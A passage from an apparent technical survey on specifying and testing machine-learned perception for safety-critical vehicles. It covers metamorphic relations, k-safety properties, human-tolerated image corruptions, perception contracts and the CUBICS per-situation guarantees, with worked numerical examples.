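A system that switches to a conservative rule when the detector's confidence is low also needs a list of objects from another sensor, because a pedestrian the detector misses entirely has no confidence score. If the system measures confidence by predictive entropy, it must switch when entropy is high, because high entropy means the predictor is uncertain. For a yes-or-no answer, entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and only 0.08 bits at 99%. The 2019 paper mistakenly gives "low predictive entropy" as an example of low confidence, so a system that followed the printed text would use the conservative rule when the detector was most certain and rely on the detector when it was least certain.

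## Requirements that compare outputs on related inputs

A rule for single outputs, such as "anything over 8 feet tall is not a pedestrian", is hard to check because a program first has to find the object in the pixels. Testers can often avoid this problem by comparing the predictor's outputs on two related inputs. For example, a detector that finds a pedestrian in a photograph should still find that pedestrian in a slightly darker copy. A program can make the copy and compare the two outputs without knowing what the photograph shows.

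### Invariants and equivariants

Salay and Czarnecki include such comparisons in their partial specifications. An invariant is a change g of the input that must leave the output of the predictor F unchanged:

F(g(x)) = F(x) for every input x.

Their example is a classifier that reports whether an image contains a pedestrian. If g moves the content of the image one pixel to the right, the answer must stay the same. An equivariant is a pair of changes, in which a given change g of the input must produce a given change g′ of the output:

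F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) for every input x.

For a program that lowers the resolution of images, rotating the input by 90° must rotate the output by 90°. A detector that outputs boxes also needs an equivariance requirement. If the content of an image moves ten pixels to the right, the box around a pedestrian must also move ten pixels to the right.

These requirements add nothing to a complete specification, which already implies them, but they can constrain outputs that a partial specification leaves open.

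Taken literally, the pedestrian invariant is too strong, because only a classifier that gives every image the same answer can satisfy it. Suppose g fills the empty column at the left edge with black. After 1,920 moves, an image 1,920 pixels wide is completely black. The answer must stay the same after every move, so the classifier has to give every image the answer it gives for a black one. Engineers therefore need a precondition, for example that every pedestrian in the image stays fully inside it. To check this, testers need to know where the pedestrians are, which they can get from a simulator or from labels.

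### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced a way of testing programs whose correct output nobody can easily work out. The tester writes a metamorphic relation, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define as

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

If the inputs satisfy the relation R_in, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_out. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input so that the pair satisfies R_in, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy R_out.

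The output relation can be looser than equivariance. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that marks possible lesions in a medical image. If the tester enlarges the image by adding a separate region, the program must still mark everything it marked before, but it may also mark something in the new region.

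For driving, *TigAug* (2025) adds synthetic weather and camera effects to images of traffic lights and requires consistent detections. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract relations from traffic rules and generate the follow-up tests.

The tester doesn't need labels but does need a correct relation. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a statement followed from a short text, and it changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment" when the input was paraphrased. But when the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms occurred because language is ambiguous and a paraphrase can change the meaning. Image changes carry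 a similar risk. If a photograph is darkened so much that a pedestrian becomes invisible, the detector is right to change its answer.

Even a real violation may be hard to act on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that developers can trace a failed test of ordinary software to a place in the code, but the cause of a metamorphic violation may lie in billions of trained parameters.

### How similar the outputs must be

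Exact equality is too strict for outputs such as bounding boxes, which may shift by a pixel without harm. *TigAug* therefore compares detections by mean average precision, which tolerates small shifts.

Valle and colleagues had to set a tolerance for the paths of robot arms. They tested five models that control an arm from camera images and a written instruction. Three of their relations require the path to stay nearly the same, after replacing a verb with a synonym, adding an object away from the target, or changing the light. Another requires a clearly different path when the instruction becomes "Don't pick the apple". The fifth moves the target object by a distance ‖Δp‖ and requires

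α‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β‖Δp‖,

where d is the distance between the old path and the new one. This is an equivariant with a tolerance. The lower bound catches an arm that ignores the move, and the upper bound catches one that overreacts.

The arm had completed its task in all 1,864 source runs, and each led to five follow-up runs. An ordinary check of task completion found 4,295 failures among the 9,320 follow-ups.

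| Tolerance | Follow-ups that violated a relation | Task failures that the relations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 77% | 640 |
| 0.2 m | 48% | 1,776 |
| 0.3 m | 25% | 2,877 |

Valle and colleagues set these tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so about 80%, 50% and 20% of distances exceed them however good or bad the robot is. The violation rates in the table are close to those figures and are therefore weak evidence about safety. In a safety requirement, the tolerance must be based on the task, such as how far the arm can stray before it hits something.

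The relations revealed problems that the task check missed, including collisions, unstable grips and jerky movements. For example, an arm could pass the task check by picking up the apple even if it knocked something over.

### k-safety properties and NOMOS

A k-safety property is a requirement that testers can check only by comparing k runs:

∀x₁, …, xₖ: pre(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ post(x₁, F(x₁), …, xₖ, F(xₖ)).

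With k = 1, this is the ordinary specification of a single output. The idea comes from computer security. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) gives the standard example: two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, so that nobody can infer the secret inputs.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, illustrate the difference with a bank's credit model. One run is enough to check that a person with no income gets no loan. Two runs are necessary to check that an applicant whom the bank refuses would also be refused with a lower income. If x₂ is the same applicant as x₁ with a lower income, the requirement is

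F(x₁) = refuse ⇒ F(x₂) = refuse.

Invariants and equivariants are 2-safety properties too, with x₂ = g(x₁) as the precondition.

Christakis and colleagues created NOMOS, a language for writing these requirements. A specification lists the inputs, preconditions and outputs, then gives Python code that calls the model, and ends with the postconditions. One example, for a dataset called COMPAS that is used to predict whether offenders will reoffend, requires that the predicted risk not fall when the number of felonies rises.

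| NOMOS code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `input x1;` | Takes one person's record from the test data |
| `var v1 := getFeat(x1, 1);` | Reads the number of felonies from the record |
| `var v2 := v1 + randInt(1, 10);` | Adds a random number from 1 to 10 |
| `var x2 := setFeat(x1, 1, v2);` | Copies the record, with the higher number |
| `requires v2 <= 20;` | Precondition: the new number is at most 20 |
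| `output d1;` and `output d2;` | Declare the two outputs |
| `d1 = predict(x1)` and `d2 = predict(x2)` | Python code that runs the model on both records |
| `ensures d1 <= d2;` | Postcondition: the second risk is at least as high, where 0 is low, 1 medium and 2 high |

A tool turns the specification into a test program. The program picks records at random and discards any pair that breaks the precondition. After 5,000 valid pairs it stops and reports the distinct violations.

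Christakis and colleagues require a model to read a sharp handwritten digit correctly if it reads a blurred copy correctly. An engineer could similarly require a detector to find a pedestrian in a sharp image if it finds that pedestrian in a blurred copy. Testing these requirements takes labels, because they apply only when the model's answer on the blurred image is correct. They are weaker than an invariant because they allow the model to fail on blurred images.

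### Twenty games of LunarLander

In LunarLander, a simple computer game, a trained model has to land a spacecraft on its legs. Chance affects the engines, so the same model may land in one game and crash in the next, even from the same starting state. If a requirement compares only two games, a model could fail it by bad luck.

Christakis and colleagues start from a state s₁ and create an easier state s₂ by lowering the ground, which gives the lander more time. The Python code then repeats three steps ten times:

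1. It draws a random seed.
2. It plays a game from s₁ with that seed and adds any win to o₁.
3. It plays a game from s₂ with the same seed and adds any win to o₂.

The postcondition is o₁ ≤ o₂, so the model must win at least as often from the easier state as from the harder one. The comparison needs 20 games, so the requirement is a 20-safety property, even though the model makes many decisions within each game.

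Suppose a model has a 50% chance of landing from either state. If all 20 games used independent seeds, o₁ would exceed o₂ in 41% of tests by chance alone. Matched seeds prevent many of these false alarms by giving both games in a pair the same sequence of random numbers. Chance can still make the second game harder, contrary to what Christakis and colleagues say. The lander flies for longer above the lower ground, and its last engine firings depend on random numbers that the first game may never have reached.

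### Violations per data set

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for six datasets, and 24 of the properties were each violated by at least one model. The last column gives the average number of distinct violations over ten repetitions, with 5,000 tests per property.

| Dataset | Model | Properties | Violated | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Neural network | 12 | 7 | 960.0 |
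| COMPAS | Decision tree | 12 | 6 | 294.8 |
| GermanCredit (loans) | Neural network | 10 | 6 | 295.2 |
| GermanCredit | Decision tree | 10 | 6 | 286.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Neural network | 1 | 1 | 22.4 |
| SpeechCommand (spoken words) | Neural network | 1 | 1 | 14.2 |
| HotelReview (positive or negative) | Neural network | 4 | 4 | 3,288.0 |
| LunarLander | Game-playing model | 2 | 2 | 3,459.0 |

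Many COMPAS properties come in logically equivalent pairs. For example, if the risk must not fall when misdemeanours rise, it must not rise when they fall. Yet the neural network had about 620 violations when the test program raised the number of misdemeanours and only four when it lowered the number. The two LunarLander properties are also equivalent, but lowering the ground produced about 125 violations and raising it about 3,335. The difference must come from which pairs of inputs the program tested. Raising a number probably creates records unlike any in the training data. Engineers should therefore test such a property in both directions and shouldn't treat the number of violations as an error rate.

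A pass can also be meaningless if the model doesn't use the input being tested. For example, a credit model that doesn't use the size of the instalments can't respond to it in the wrong direction. Four of the six properties that no model violated concern information that almost never affected the models' outputs.

Developers can use violations to improve a model. Christakis and colleagues trained ten LunarLander models normally and gave ten others extra training from the starting states that had led to violations. When they compared the best versions from each pair of training runs, the extra training had reduced violations in eight pairs and increased them in none. But once developers have trained a model on a property, they need fresh starting states to test it fairly.

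### Image changes that people tolerate

The invariant "fog must not change the output" has to specify how much fog it covers. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human judgment to set this limit. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the predictor's either.

They needed a measure of how much an image has changed for a human viewer. The settings of the image software are no use for this, because the same brightness setting makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one. Hu and colleagues instead define the visual change as

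Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the image, and otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains. A VIF of 1 means that quality is unaffected. A separate measure identifies changes too small to see. A Δv of 1 means that nothing recognisable is left.

About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. They gave 40,000 answers on changed images and 40,000 on the originals, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each of eight changes, Hu and colleagues sorted the images by Δv and looked for the point where people's answers became significantly worse.

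| Change | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The two limits belong to two classes of requirement. Correctness-preservation requires

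accuracy on images with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy on the original images.

For frost, t_c is 0.84. Prediction-preservation compares the predictor's answers before and after the change and needs no labels:

share of answers kept when Δv ≤ t_p ≥ share kept when Δv ≤ ε.

For frost, t_p is 0.91. The small value ε selects the images that have barely changed, so the standard is how often the predictor keeps its answer on them.

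The limits apply only to similar images and the same task. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, both frost limits were 0.61. Engineers who want limits for images of pedestrians from a car's camera would have to repeat the experiment.

### The results for 13 models

None of the 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence. On frosted images, the accuracy of the widely used ResNet50 fell from 99.57% to 99.07%, which more than doubled its error rate. The worst results were for contrast on the CIFAR-10 images, where one model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3%.

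Models that lost little accuracy were not always consistent. Under JPEG compression, one of the seven CIFAR-10 models had the second-smallest loss of accuracy but was the worst at keeping its predictions unchanged.

The failure of all 13 models is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model passes only if

drop in accuracy + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0.

For ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, the drop was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that standard deviation, a model that did equally well on both sets of images would also fail, because the left-hand side would be about 1.0. The same burden of proof should apply to models and people. A model passes only if there is proof that its performance did not drop, whereas the range that people "tolerate" extends until there is proof that their performance did.

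### Consistent errors and poor baselines

A predictor that always gives the same answer satisfies every requirement that its output stay the same. For example, a detector that never recognises wheelchair users passes every test that checks whether adding rain to a photograph of one changes the result. *Gimitest* (2026), on testing game-playing and control models, describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a language model passes consistency tests meant to expose false statements if it repeats the same false statement however the question is phrased.

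Testers can add relations that require the output to change. For example, if they insert a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road, the detector must report one more person than before. A constant predictor always fails this test. If testers also label the source images, an invariant lets them use the same label for every changed version, so one labelled photograph and ten changes give eleven test cases with a known expected output.

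Correctness-preservation uses labels, but it compares a model's accuracy on frosted images only with the same model's accuracy on clean ones. A model that is right on 60% of both satisfies the formula, while ResNet50 fails it despite being right on over 99% of both. The requirement also averages over all images up to the limit, so good results in light frost can offset poor results in heavy frost. A safety requirement should therefore also set a minimum accuracy, separately for light and heavy frost.

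Part of this group addressed both problems two years later. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, plot accuracy against Δv over the whole range from 0 to 1, once for people and once for the model. They then calculate

1 − (people's average lead over the model) / (people's average accuracy),

where the lead counts only where people do better. A score of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. With 16 object categories, a model that always gave the same answer would score very low. For frost, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.52, and further training on changed images raised this to 0.69. Shen and colleagues apply the same formula to consistency, however, and there a constant predictor would still get a perfect score.

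### Whether people are the right standard

Shen and colleagues tested 21 models on 14 kinds of change, with 7,718 participants. No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. But with Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85, so engineers can require better than human performance.

Human performance can also be too low a standard. Participants saw a still image for a fifth of a second, whereas a driver can watch a moving scene for longer. People may also fail in the conditions that matter most. For example, the human-tolerated range excludes fog too thick for a driver to see a pedestrian, but the car can still hit the pedestrian in that fog. If thick fog is part of the operational design domain, the detector has to work in it or the car has to slow down.

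In other cases the standard may be stricter than safety requires. People tolerated JPEG compression up to a Δv of 0.94, but engineers choose how strongly a car compresses its images and can avoid such extreme settings.

Changes that affect people equally can affect a predictor differently. Participants responded almost identically to Gaussian and uniform noise, but most models performed better with uniform noise. Testers can reuse the human data for similar kinds of noise, but they still have to test the predictor on each kind.

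### Synthetic and real weather

Hu and colleagues made all their changes with software. Synthetic frost is usually a semi-transparent picture of frost laid over the photograph. Real frost on a windscreen is out of focus because it is close to the camera. It also scatters headlamp light and stays in the same place from frame to frame. A predictor that works with synthetic frost may therefore still fail in real frost.

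In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They measured how closely the models' scores on synthetically corrupted images correlated with their scores on real photographs taken in bad conditions.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
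| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The real photographs included no frost, so the study does not show how well the frost limits of 0.84 and 0.91 apply in real frost.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic changes are a reliable substitute on average. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, with a strong correlation for snow but weak correlations for fog and brightness. This may be enough for choosing between models, but not for a safety requirement. If every model lost 5 points in synthetic fog and 30 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic test would underestimate the loss by 25 points. Testers need at least some real images of each condition to measure this difference.

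### When the predictor involves chance

An invariant assumes that the predictor gives one output per input. With stochastic inference, two outputs can differ even if the change to the image had no effect. Suppose a detector finds a certain pedestrian in 95% of runs, both before and after the tester adds light rain. One run on each image will still give different answers with a probability of

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%.

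Cho and colleagues conclude that such variation is not a major concern when testing language models. It still matters for a safety test, because testers can't tell from a single mismatch whether the rain or chance caused it. They also shouldn't discard mismatches that don't recur in every run, because a detector that stops detecting a pedestrian in three runs out of ten after a little rain is still dangerous.

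The requirement therefore has to compare probabilities, not single outputs:

|P(F(x) reports the pedestrian) − P(F(g(x)) reports the pedestrian)| ≤ δ.

Here the probability comes from the predictor's own randomness, and δ is the largest difference that engineers accept. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* describes AgentAssay, a method for language-model agents, whose runs also vary. It allows a verdict of inconclusive as well as pass or fail.

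Ahmadian and Torfah's logic can express such requirements by using averages and maxima over runs instead of "for every run". One of their examples limits the largest difference in the probability of an output between two secrets with the same public input. If we replace the secret with the weather, the example requires a detector's largest difference over all images x to be at most δ. They tested their method on programs that might leak information, not on trained models. Repeated runs are enough to estimate the difference for one image, but finding the largest difference over all images is much harder because a random sample may not contain the worst image.

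Testers can reduce the number of runs by matching seeds, as in LunarLander. If a detector uses dropout, the same seed can switch off the same parts of the network for both images, so the remaining difference comes from the rain. The average difference in detection rates over many seeds is the same as with independent runs, but the difference usually varies less from seed to seed.

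## Limiting the error to what the rest of the system tolerates

A lane detector that places the car 20 centimetres too far to the left does no harm if the steering still keeps the car in its lane. Engineers can therefore start from the controller, the code that turns the predictor's output into steering or braking, and work out which errors it can tolerate. They then only have to specify where the car must not go, which is usually much easier than defining a lane in pixels.

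### Perception contracts

The approach treats the vehicle as a loop. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, which appeared in September 2026 but cites nothing later than 2023, writes it as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e))).

Here x is the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and e is the environment, such as the amount of fog. The function h represents the camera and the predictor, g is the controller, and f describes how the vehicle moves. Engineers first find a set R of safe states that the vehicle never leaves if the controller receives the true values.

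A perception contract is a map M that gives each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. It must satisfy two conditions, where E′ is a chosen part of the environment:

- conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and e in E′;
- correctness: f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R for every x in R.

Conformance means that all the predictor's actual outputs in those environments lie in the permitted set. Correctness means that the next state is in R no matter which permitted output the controller receives. If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays in R.

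It is difficult to choose an M that keeps the vehicle safe and that a real predictor can satisfy. If M permits every output, any predictor conforms, but the controller may steer the vehicle off the road. Permitting only the true value keeps the vehicle safe, but no real predictor conforms.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A car must stay within 0.9 metres of the lane centre. Its state x is its distance from the centre, with positive values to the right. Once a second, the predictor outputs an estimate y, and the controller moves the car sideways by half of y, back towards where it believes the centre to be. Wind can push the car up to 0.1 metres either way. The next position is

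x′ = x − 0.5y + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

Suppose the predictor's error is never larger than b. The worst case is a car at the edge, with the predictor understating the distance by b and the wind blowing outwards. The car stays in its lane if

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5b + 0.1 ≤ 0.9, so b ≤ 0.7.

The largest safe error bound is therefore 0.7 metres, but it depends on the steering rule. If the controller corrected only a fifth of the estimated distance, the bound would fall to 0.4 metres, so a change to the steering code can make an unchanged predictor unsafe.

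A single bound is stricter than necessary for most positions. Solving for y at each position gives permitted outputs from 2x − 1.6 to 2x + 1.6. The last column leaves out the wind and shows a different requirement, that no step may take the car further from the centre.

| True position x | Permitted outputs if the car must stay within 0.9 m | Permitted outputs if it must never move further from the centre |
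|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.6 to 1.6 m | 0 m only |
| 0.1 m | −1.4 to 1.8 m | 0 to 0.4 m |
| 0.5 m | −0.6 to 2.6 m | 0 to 2.0 m |
| 0.9 m | 0.2 to 3.4 m | 0 to 3.6 m |

At the right-hand edge, the predictor is allowed to overstate the distance by up to 2.5 metres but understate it by up to 0.7 metres. An ordinary accuracy requirement would set the same limit for both errors.

The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian detector. Suppose a car needs 15 metres to stop and travels 1.5 metres between images. The contract can permit a miss when the pedestrian is at least 16.5 metres away, because the car can still stop after the next image, but it must forbid any miss at shorter distances. Burton wants requirements to specify how many successive errors the system tolerates, and here that number depends on how far away the pedestrian is when first visible. If that distance is 30 metres, the detector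 may miss the pedestrian in the first ten images but not in the eleventh.

### Building a contract from data

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, developed the method in 2022, before it had its present name. They applied it to a simulated electric car in a lane 4 metres wide. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, from which other code calculates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. The construction has three steps:

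1. Divide the states into cells. The finest grid had 160, covering positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15° off.
2. For each cell, run the perception software on simulated images and fit a linear function from the true values to its outputs. This gives the centre of the permitted set, which shifts if the software has a systematic error.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the nearest output to that centre that would make the car break the requirement, and set the radius of the permitted set just below that distance.

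The third step ensures correctness. Hsieh and colleagues also checked the steering code together with the contract, using a program verifier. Conformance is different because nobody has a formula for how a road in a given light turns into an image. They could only measure the share of outputs that fell inside the permitted set. If p̂ is this share among n independent samples, the true share p satisfies

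p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 300 images and δ = 0.1, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 90% confidence. That confidence applies to each cell separately. For all 160 bounds to hold together with 90% confidence, the margin would have to be about 11 points.

Measured conformance was above 90% in some cells but close to zero near the lane centre, where a car is about as safe as it can be. It was low there because the proof required that the car's combined error in position and heading never increase, which leaves hardly any tolerance at the centre, as in the last column of the example. An earlier version, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), tried three ways of measuring the error, and the region of low conformance moved each time. Low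 conformance can therefore result from an overly strict requirement as well as from a bad predictor.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, introduced the term "perception contract" and relaxed this requirement so that the car must move towards the centre only when it is far enough away. They also used a program to search for the contract. A learning algorithm proposes a decision tree that covers all the observed outputs, and a verifier looks for a permitted output that breaks the requirement. If the verifier finds one, the algorithm tries again with that counterexample. One resulting contract compares sums of the true and estimated values with thresholds such as 0.163 and 0.859. People can read such a rule, but Astorga and colleagues doubt that anyone could have written it by hand.

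Testing against a contract can reveal errors that a test of the whole car misses. In the invented example, suppose the car is at 0.9 metres and the predictor outputs 0.1. If the wind blows inwards, the car moves to 0.75 metres and passes the driving test, but if the wind blows outwards, the car moves to 0.95 metres and leaves its permitted range. The output violates the contract in both cases. But to apply the contract, testers need the car's true position, from a simulator or from precise sensors on a test track.

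### Finding the environments in which a contract holds

Sometimes no contract satisfies both conditions in every environment of interest. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm to reduce the set of environments until a contract satisfies both. Their main case is a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes around the approach path. The environment consists of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

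The algorithm samples positions and environments, runs the perception software and fits a permitted set that contains a chosen share of the outputs. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if the controller received any permitted output. If some of these paths leave the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes environments with large errors and fits a new contract. If all the paths from a group leave the boxes at some point, it reports a counterexample.

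Li and colleagues wanted 90% conformance, a margin of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence. This takes about 34,500 samples by the formula above, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the algorithm produced a contract that excluded most environments with very dim or very bright light, as well as a region of nearly normal light in which glare from the sun hid the runway markings. But in some dim conditions, the sun provided enough extra light for a safe landing.

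They applied the same method to a drone that flies through a series of gates.

| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance required | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples used to fit the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during new simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in rejected environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

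The flights suggest that the algorithm separated good environments from bad ones quite well. But they don't complete the safety proof, which requires every output to meet the contract. On average, 14 of the roughly 1,000 outputs in each landing fell outside it. One of the 30 landings left the region the algorithm had calculated, though it stayed inside the boxes. A single output outside the contract is often harmless, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after it.

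The percentage also doesn't show whether the violations are scattered or consecutive, as many missed images of a taxiway sign are. Consecutive violations just before touchdown could be dangerous even at 98.6%, so engineers can't convert the figure into a probability of a safe landing.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes conditions in operation follow the same distribution as in the samples. They varied only two quantities in the main case, so their contract does not cover a dirty lens or an unfamiliar runway. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) derives a probabilistic safety guarantee from a model of perception built from samples, then separately checks whether the guarantee holds in a new deployment. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends Li and colleagues'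 method from keeping a system inside a safe set to making it settle towards a desired path, and uses it to find operating domains.

### Correcting errors while driving

A moving car doesn't know its true state, so it can't look up M(x). It can, however, ask the reverse question, namely which states could have produced the output y:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses this set to make driving more cautious. If the lane detector reports 0.2 metres and the true distance could be from 0 to 0.6 metres, the controller steers as if it were 0.6. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a similar method, a learned function that gives the possible error for each perceived value.

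The 2026 paper tested the correction in a driving simulator, where a car had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with trained detectors for vehicles and lanes. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average.

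A second neural network estimated the possible states. It was trained on part of a set of 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs, and on unseen data its estimate included the true state 91.2% of the time. The paper traces all 12 remaining failures to estimates that left out the true state. Nine of these failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, though all three controllers drove the same tracks in the same weather. This fits the invented example, in which the tolerable error depends on the steering rule.

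*VISION-SLS* (2026) goes further and designs the path and the controller together to suit the perception error. In a comparison on a small autonomous racing car, it was safe in 100% of cases, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee also requires a valid upper bound on the error.

### CUBICS and guarantees by situation

Conformance can differ greatly between clear weather and fog, so a single figure for all conditions is hard to interpret. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) gives each learned component a separate guarantee for each situation (a combination of conditions, such as rain at night). This resembles the division into partial operational domains, but CUBICS also tracks how much evidence supports each guarantee.

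For every situation, it counts r successes and s failures and calculates

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

In subjective logic, a method for calculating with incomplete evidence, belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Uncertainty is 1 when there is no data and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half.

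Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to an object detector on 10,000 images from a public driving dataset, counting each person in an image as one trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
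| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

Herd and colleagues are too generous when they give fog at dawn or dusk as an example of a situation where recall appears adequate but more tests are needed. If the 22 trials were independent, a detector with a recall of 65% would find five people or fewer in less than one in 10,000 such samples. Several of the 22 people may have been in the same image, which would weaken this evidence, but a recall of 25% is inadequate either way.

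For an overall guarantee, CUBICS weights the situations by how often they occur. The expected recall is again 65.3%, but the uncertainty is 21 times higher than for the pooled data. Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled figure can understate the uncertainty. This is true if the car will meet a different mix of conditions, but if the mix stays the same, sorting the same images into groups doesn't make their average less certain. The increase comes at least partly from the rules for combining opinions, so it isn't a measured margin of error.

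CUBICS can also update its guarantees during operation, for example while the component runs without controlling the car. The car may not know which situation it is in. If it puts the probability of clear weather at 80% and of fog at 20%, one failure adds 0.8 failures to the first and 0.2 to the second. This ignores the fact that a failure itself makes fog more likely. If the detector misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog, the probability of fog after a miss is

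(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.35) ≈ 35%.

CUBICS therefore assigns too few failures to fog, which makes fog look safer than it is. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-weather results to bad weather, the guarantees for bad weather became more optimistic, most visibly where there were few data.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, CUBICS recovered those rates after 5,000 steps. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, including a constant failure rate within each situation. Retraining the detector breaks that assumption, but CUBICS still gives old results the same weight as new ones.

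CUBICS also treats missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing someone directly ahead. Herd and colleagues did not combine the two approaches, but engineers could do so by counting an output as a success if it lies within the perception contract. The guarantee for each situation would then concern errors that matter for control.

### Errors that combine

A system may tolerate each of two errors alone but not both at once. In the invented lane example, suppose that an error in the estimated heading can push the car sideways by up to h metres per step. The car stays in its lane if

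0.5b + h ≤ 0.35.

The position error b can be up to 0.7 metres if the heading is perfect, and the heading error h can be up to 0.35 metres if the position is perfect. If engineers wrote these limits as separate requirements, a predictor could meet both and still put the car 1.25 metres from the centre. Hsieh and colleagues avoid this by setting a single radius for position and heading together.

This is harder across components, which different teams may develop and test. Herd and colleagues suggest that one component's guarantee could serve as evidence for the next component's assumptions, but they have tested CUBICS only on individual components. Components that share a camera or operate in the same weather will often fail together, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates, just as they can't for successive images of the same sign.

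## Deciding pass or fail from a finite number of runs

A tester can count failures but can't observe the probability of failure. To test the requirement that a taxiing aircraft's sign detection fail for fewer than 2 in 10,000 No Entry signs, the tester therefore needs a rule that turns a failure count into "pass" or "fail". Any such rule will sometimes pass a component that doesn't meet the requirement, and the tester has to decide in advance how often that may happen.

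### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component misses each sign with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a component exactly at the limit may pass with a probability of at most α, then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

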